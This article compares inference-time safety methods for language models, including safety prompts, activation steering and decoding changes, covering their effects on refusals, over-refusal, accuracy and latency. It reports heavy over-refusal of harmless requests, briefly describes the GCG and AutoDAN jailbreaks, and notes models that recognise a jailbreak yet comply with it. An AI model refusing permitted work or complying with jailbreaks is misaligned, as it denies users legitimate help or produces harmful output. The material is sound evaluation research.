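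More filters wouldn't solve the whole problem, because many failures have no clear boundary to enforce. A classifier can learn to recognise instructions for making a nerve agent, but to block every false statement it would have to distinguish true from false claims on every topic the model discusses. Even then, the user would still not have a correct answer.

A filter also screens only the traffic that passes through it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the company's bioweapon classifiers did not cover these contractor chats for 11 months. Safety training, however imperfect, is present wherever the model runs, while an operator has to connect a filter to every route people can use to reach the model.

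## Eight methods measured side by side

Anthropic published figures for both the computation and the refusals its filters add, but few developers of inference-time methods do this. Si and colleagues reviewed 27 papers, most of them about reducing unsafe outputs or jailbreaks. Eight of the papers report running time, and two of those also report memory. Five test for over-refusal and two for social bias. The papers also use different models and questions, so a developer usually can't use them to tell which of two methods has the larger tax.

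The team ran eight methods on the same four models with the same tests and published the results in April 2026.

### The methods, models and tests

Half of the methods change the text that the model reads:

- Meta's default system prompt for Llama 2 asks the model to answer safely and responsibly.
- SAGE tells the model to check every request for harmful content, including harmful tasks hidden inside innocent ones, and then to refuse or help.
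- Goal Prioritization states that safety comes before helpfulness, shows one refusal and one helpful answer, and asks for a brief safety check before the final answer.
- Intention Analysis has the model work out what the user really wants in one turn and answer in the next.

Two methods edit the model's activations:

- Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) adds a steering vector. One version, CAA-R, targets refusal. The other, CAA-H, targets flattery and is meant to make answers more truthful.
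- Spectral Editing of Activations (SEA) keeps the parts of an activation that are typical of good examples and suppresses those typical of bad ones. SEA-T uses examples of true and false statements, and SEA-B uses examples of biased and unbiased answers.

The remaining two change how the program picks each token:

- DoLa compares the predictions of the model's last layer with those of earlier layers, and favours tokens whose support grows from layer to layer.
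- ROSE runs the model under two prompts, one that asks for good behaviour and one that invites bad behaviour, and penalises tokens that the bad prompt favours.

In ROSE, a token's new score is its score under the good prompt minus λ times its score under the bad one. Suppose "Sure" scores 3 and "Sorry" scores 2.5 under the good prompt, and they score 4 and 0.5 under the bad prompt. With λ at 0.5, "Sure" gets a new score of 1 and "Sorry" gets 2.25, so the model now begins with "Sorry".

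The study tests the instruct versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. These models have already had alignment training, so the study measures what each method adds to the existing alignment tax.

Si and colleagues measured refusals of harmful requests on HarmBench and of harmless ones on XSTest. They used multiple-choice questions to test truthfulness (TruthfulQA), reliance on stereotypes (BBQ) and general knowledge (MMLU). Another model, Gemma 3 27B, rated answers to the open-ended questions of MT-Bench from 1 to 10. The team also tried two automated jailbreaks, GCG and AutoDAN, on the three smaller models. GCG adds a meaningless string of characters to the request, and AutoDAN keeps rewriting the request until it works.

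Here are the results for Mistral 7B. The second version of DoLa did almost exactly as well as the one shown.

| Where the method acts | Mistral 7B with | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | nothing added | 67.5% | 9% | 55.6% | 8.18 |
| Prompt | Llama 2 system prompt | 90.0% | 23% | 52.1% | 7.84 |
| Prompt | SAGE | 100% | 100% | 26.1% | 9.05 |
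| Prompt | Goal Prioritization | 99.0% | 38% | 32.8% | 8.93 |
| Prompt | Intention Analysis | 99.0% | 36% | 30.1% | 7.36 |
| Activations | CAA-R | 75.0% | 19% | 55.6% | 5.59 |
| Activations | CAA-H | 79.0% | 18% | 55.6% | 1.74 |
| Activations | SEA-T | 67.0% | 7% | 55.7% | 7.90 |
| Activations | SEA-B | 51.0% | 4% | 56.5% | 5.07 |
| Token choice | DoLa | 70.0% | 5% | 55.6% | 8.18 |
| Token choice | ROSE | 82.5% | 12% | 52.4% | 7.16 |

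Taken at face value, these results show that no method made Mistral much safer without a loss elsewhere. The three longer prompts came closest to stopping harmful answers, but they lowered accuracy on BBQ from 87% to between 47% and 62%. ROSE cut the success rate of GCG from 78% to 18% and raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 49% to 56%, but it lowered accuracy on BBQ by 19 points. DoLa had little effect, good or bad. However, several of the largest losses may come from how the study measured them.

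### When a helpful answer counts as a refusal

With SAGE, Mistral, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B all refused every harmless request on XSTest, yet Mistral's MT-Bench score rose. These results could both be correct, because the XSTest requests look harmful and the MT-Bench requests don't. But an evaluation error would be a simpler explanation for a refusal rate of exactly 100% on three different models.

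Si and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list. The list includes "I cannot" and "As an", but also ordinary words such as "harmful", "illegal" and "malicious". SAGE prompts the model to look for harmful content, so an answer that reports finding nothing harmful and then addresses the question in full could count as a refusal.

The same flaw can exaggerate safety. If a model gives instructions for a crime and adds that the crime is illegal, the phrase count records a refusal. Another of SAGE's results suggests some fault, because AutoDAN's success rate with SAGE rose from 76% to 100% against Mistral but was 1% or less against the two smaller Llama models.

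*Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced SAGE, provides better evidence that the method improves safety. Its team is different from the one behind FaithSteer-BENCH. The paper reports that models often recognise a jailbreak when asked to classify it but fulfil it when asked to answer. Qwen2.5 7B correctly classified 84% of one set of disguised requests but resisted only 8% of them. SAGE's prompt makes the model classify each request before answering.

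Because keyword counts can mislead, Ding and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how harmful the answers were, from 1 to 5. Across seven jailbreaks, SAGE lowered the average for Llama 3.1 8B from 3.20 to 1.06. The researchers didn't test harmless requests that look harmful, so it is unclear how often SAGE refuses them.

*SoK* (2026), a September review of jailbreak attacks and defences, gives a better estimate for some of the other prompts. It tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the four models in Si and colleagues' study, and used GPT-5-mini to judge the model's answers to XSTest, which also contains harmful requests.

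| Llama 3.1 8B with | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| nothing added | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| In-Context Defense (example refusals in the prompt) | 2.0% | 7.2% |
| Goal Prioritization | 0.0% | 17.6% |
| Self-Reminder (a reminder to be responsible) | 2.0% | 22.0% |
| Intention Analysis | 0.5% | 32.4% |
| SafeDecoding (uses fine-tuning) | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Aligner (rewriting) | 23.8% | 16.4% |

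Safety prompts therefore do cause over-refusal, sometimes a lot of it, but far from always. Intention Analysis quadrupled the refusal rate while preventing harmful answers to about four requests in 200. The model gave so few unsafe answers to begin with that most of these defences had little room to improve safety on this test.

The table also covers rewriting, which Si and colleagues left out because it took too long to run. The rewriter, Aligner, made the model both less safe and more likely to refuse harmless requests. Since Aligner acts only after the model finishes its draft, it must have turned some correct refusals into harmful answers, which is a risk of using an older, weaker rewriter on a model that already behaves well.

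SafeDecoding, the fine-tuned alternative in Pan and colleagues' small comparison, refused 54.4% of harmless questions there with Llama 2. In the eight-method comparison, it refused slightly fewer than the unmodified model did. The two studies used different questions, but the gap is wide enough to caution against ranking training and inference-time methods on results from one old model.

### A knowledge test that misses the damage

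MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Llama 2 7B scored 23.7% before Si and colleagues applied any of the methods. The small losses on this model therefore mean almost nothing, because the test couldn't measure the loss of knowledge it hadn't detected in the first place.

The prompts' large losses on the newer models are also doubtful. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 45.4% to exactly 22.0% with both SAGE and Goal Prioritization, and Llama 2 7B also scored exactly 22.0% with three of the four prompts. The scores could match because the models chose the same letter for every question, which would make the score equal to the share of questions for which that letter is correct. A prompt that asks for a safety check before the answer could cause this by interfering with how the test reads the model's choice.

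The baselines also suggest a problem with the set-up. Ding and colleagues measured 75% on MMLU for the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B, 30 points higher than Si and colleagues did. In their tests of Qwen2.5 7B, the prompts did much less harm.

| Qwen2.5 7B with | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| nothing added | 72% | 93% |
| SAGE | 71% | 93% |
| Intention Analysis | 69% | 88% |
| Goal Prioritization | 61% | 88% |

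Ding and colleagues had an interest in SAGE doing well but no obvious reason to favor an unmodified model. GPT-4o separately rated the quality of answers to ordinary requests, and the rating fell from 4.58 to 4.39 out of 5 with SAGE. This contradicts the rise on MT-Bench that Si and colleagues found with most models. Goal Prioritization probably does have a real performance tax, since it lost 11 points on MMLU here and its rating fell to 3.92.

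Steering has the opposite problem, because its MMLU results make it look harmless. On Mistral and both Llama 3.1 models, the two CAA vectors left MMLU accuracy unchanged to the third decimal place. A vector that reduces Mistral's MT-Bench score from 8.18 to 1.74 should change at least a few of up to 1,000 answers, and the same vectors did change accuracy on BBQ and TruthfulQA. The most likely explanation is that the edit was not active during the MMLU test, so the unchanged accuracy does not show that CAA preserves knowledge.

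On Llama 3.1 70B, SEA-B raised MMLU accuracy from 63.8% to 72.2% but lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.95 to 1.81. A developer who tested the model only on multiple-choice questions like MMLU's would have missed that it could barely write an answer.

### Steering settings that did not transfer

With CAA-H, Mistral's answers averaged exactly 500.0 tokens, compared with 311 without it. This suggests that every answer hit a length limit, which can happen when a model rambles or repeats itself without stopping. The vector also lowered MT-Bench scores from 6.96 to 3.36 on Llama 2 7B and from 8.95 to 6.40 on Llama 3.1 70B.

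Si and colleagues took the layer and strength from earlier work and used the same strength for every model. Their comparison fairly tests what happens when a developer copies published settings, but it is a poor guide to what careful tuning for each model could achieve.

SEA's settings transferred poorly too. SEA-T reduced quality only slightly on the three smaller models, but it lowered Llama 3.1 70B's MT-Bench score to 1.00, the lowest possible. SEA-B had learned from BBQ's own training questions, yet it raised Mistral's BBQ score by only 2.6 points and lowered its MT-Bench score by three. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered BBQ accuracy by 11 points and the MT-Bench score to 1.01.

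Some of these failures appear as safety failures because garbled text contains no refusal phrases and is therefore counted as a successful attack. With SEA-B, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90.5% to 7%, and GCG's measured success rate was 99%. The model had become useless, so these figures don't show that it was giving usable instructions for causing harm.

CAA-R's vector was meant to increase refusals of harmful requests, but on the two Llama 3.1 models it lowered them by about four or five points, while the flattery vector raised them by more than eight. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that steering one behaviour often changes others. It measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the rest in three open models, and found cases where steering behaviour A strengthened B but steering B weakened A. The similarity between two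 vectors explained at most 23% of their influence on each other, so a developer can't predict side effects just by comparing vectors.

### Why longer prompts did not slow the answers

With Goal Prioritization, Llama 2 7B processed about ten times as many input tokens per request, but the average response took slightly less time. The next table gives the averages for MT-Bench questions, with the time per answer token calculated from the other columns.

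| Llama 2 7B with | Tokens read | Tokens in answer | Seconds per answer | Milliseconds per answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing added | 86 | 324 | 8.6 | 27 |
| SAGE | 273 | 336 | 9.6 | 29 |
| Goal Prioritization | 896 | 240 | 8.2 | 34 |
| CAA-R | 86 | 403 | 10.8 | 27 |
| DoLa | 86 | 237 | 10.4 | 44 |
| ROSE | 410 | 356 | 19.3 | 54 |

As with URIAL's prompt, the extra text adds little delay because the model reads it in parallel. The length of the answer matters far more. Goal Prioritization shortened the average answer by a quarter, which more than made up for the extra reading even though each token took 27% longer. On Llama 3.1 70B, where answers became slightly longer, the average response took 8% more time.

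Delay also doesn't measure how much computation a method uses. With Goal Prioritization, Llama 2 7B processed 2.8 times as many tokens per request as before. Caching the fixed part of the prompt would remove much of that work, but a busy service without caching could handle fewer users. The model's MT-Bench score also fell from 6.96 to 6.24, so users may have waited less because the answers were shorter and less helpful.

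CAA-R added two seconds to the average response time because its answers were longer, while the time per token stayed the same. DoLa slowed the model considerably, although it changed little else. Its responses took about 20% longer in total even though they were much shorter, because the time per token rose by between 61% and 106% on the four models.

ROSE roughly doubled the response time on every model, as expected from a method that computes each token's scores twice. Its peak memory use was only about 4% higher than that of the unmodified Llama 2 7B.

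Ding and colleagues describe SAGE's overhead as negligible, but their timings can't confirm this because they compared SAGE with other defences, not with an unmodified model. Also, half of their test requests were jailbreaks, which a good defence answers with a short refusal, so the average time would be longer on normal traffic.

### Combining methods

Each family has different strengths, but none of the eight combinations that Si and colleagues tried on Llama 2 7B improved safety, truthfulness and bias all at once. Each combination used a prompt, a version of SEA, and either DoLa or ROSE. The table shows four of the eight.

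| Llama 2 7B with | Harmful requests refused | TruthfulQA | BBQ | MT-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing added | 98.5% | 31.5% | 46.1% | 6.96 | 40% |
| system prompt, SEA-T, DoLa | 100% | 33.7% | 42.9% | 6.20 | 83% |
| system prompt, SEA-T, ROSE | 98.5% | 36.2% | 42.0% | 5.91 | 37% |
| Intention Analysis, SEA-T, ROSE | 100% | 41.4% | 35.8% | 6.34 | 81% |
| system prompt, SEA-B, ROSE | 85.0% | 35.9% | 47.1% | 1.89 | 42% |

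Si and colleagues rate the combination with DoLa best overall. That is too generous for a system that refuses 83% of harmless requests, even if the phrase count exaggerates that figure. Llama 2 7B was also an awkward choice for this experiment because it already refused 197 of 200 harmful requests, so no combination could make it much safer on that test.

The side effects of combined methods were not the sum of their separate side effects. Intention Analysis alone lowered the MT-Bench score to 4.98, but adding SEA-T and ROSE brought it back to 6.34. Nobody can yet predict such interactions, and *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, a May 2026 survey, lists combining several controls as an open problem. Si and colleagues don't report running times for the combinations, but any that include ROSE presumably take at least twice as long as the unmodified model.

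One of the success measures, watermark strength, also breaks down here. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that helps software recognise machine-written text. In the version tested, the model favours a changing set of "green" words, and a higher share of green words counts as a better-preserved watermark. That share reached 99.7% in a combination that scored 1.23 on MT-Bench, so repetitive nonsense can evidently carry a very strong watermark.

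### How far the costs moved

Even with these faults, the study supports part of the case for relocation. All eight methods avoid retraining, but ROSE makes the user wait twice as long for every response. The timings are the study's most dependable numbers because they don't depend on phrase counts or a judge's opinion. *SoK* (2026), a different review from May with the same short title, reports that defences that avoid fine-tuning often shift the extra computation to inference by running the model several times or calling a second one, while fine-tuning adds very little work per request.

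*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 defences on six open models and found that where the cost falls depends on how a defence works. Defences that process several altered copies of a request used the most extra tokens. Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering, let through 0% to 8.5% of harmful requests, but on one model it refused more than half of the harmless XSTest requests outright. A simple check for unnatural text best preserved accuracy on hard questions but barely reduced the share of harmful requests that the models answered.

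Their results also show that it is unsafe to assume a method has a fixed tax. Goal Prioritization cut the share of harmful requests answered from 18.1% to 7.5% on a DeepSeek model, but raised it from 7.5% to 25.6% on Llama 3.1 8B. The September *SoK* tested the same method on the same set of requests and nominally the same Llama model, and found that the share fell to zero. The judges differed, and the teams may have set up the prompt differently, but the two Llama results can't both be good estimates of what a developer should expect.

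To show that a cost has moved rather than been added, a study also needs a model trained to the same level of safety. Si and colleagues have no such model. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), research on steering mostly compares steering methods with one another or with prompts, and rarely with fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues did include fine-tuned models in SteerScope, but trained them on a few dozen examples of everyday concepts rather than for safety or honesty.

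None of these comparisons was a proper test, which would train one copy of a base model and apply an inference-time method to a second, frozen copy. Researchers would adjust the training and the method until both copies fulfilled the same share of harmful requests, and only then compare their abilities, over-refusal and total computation.
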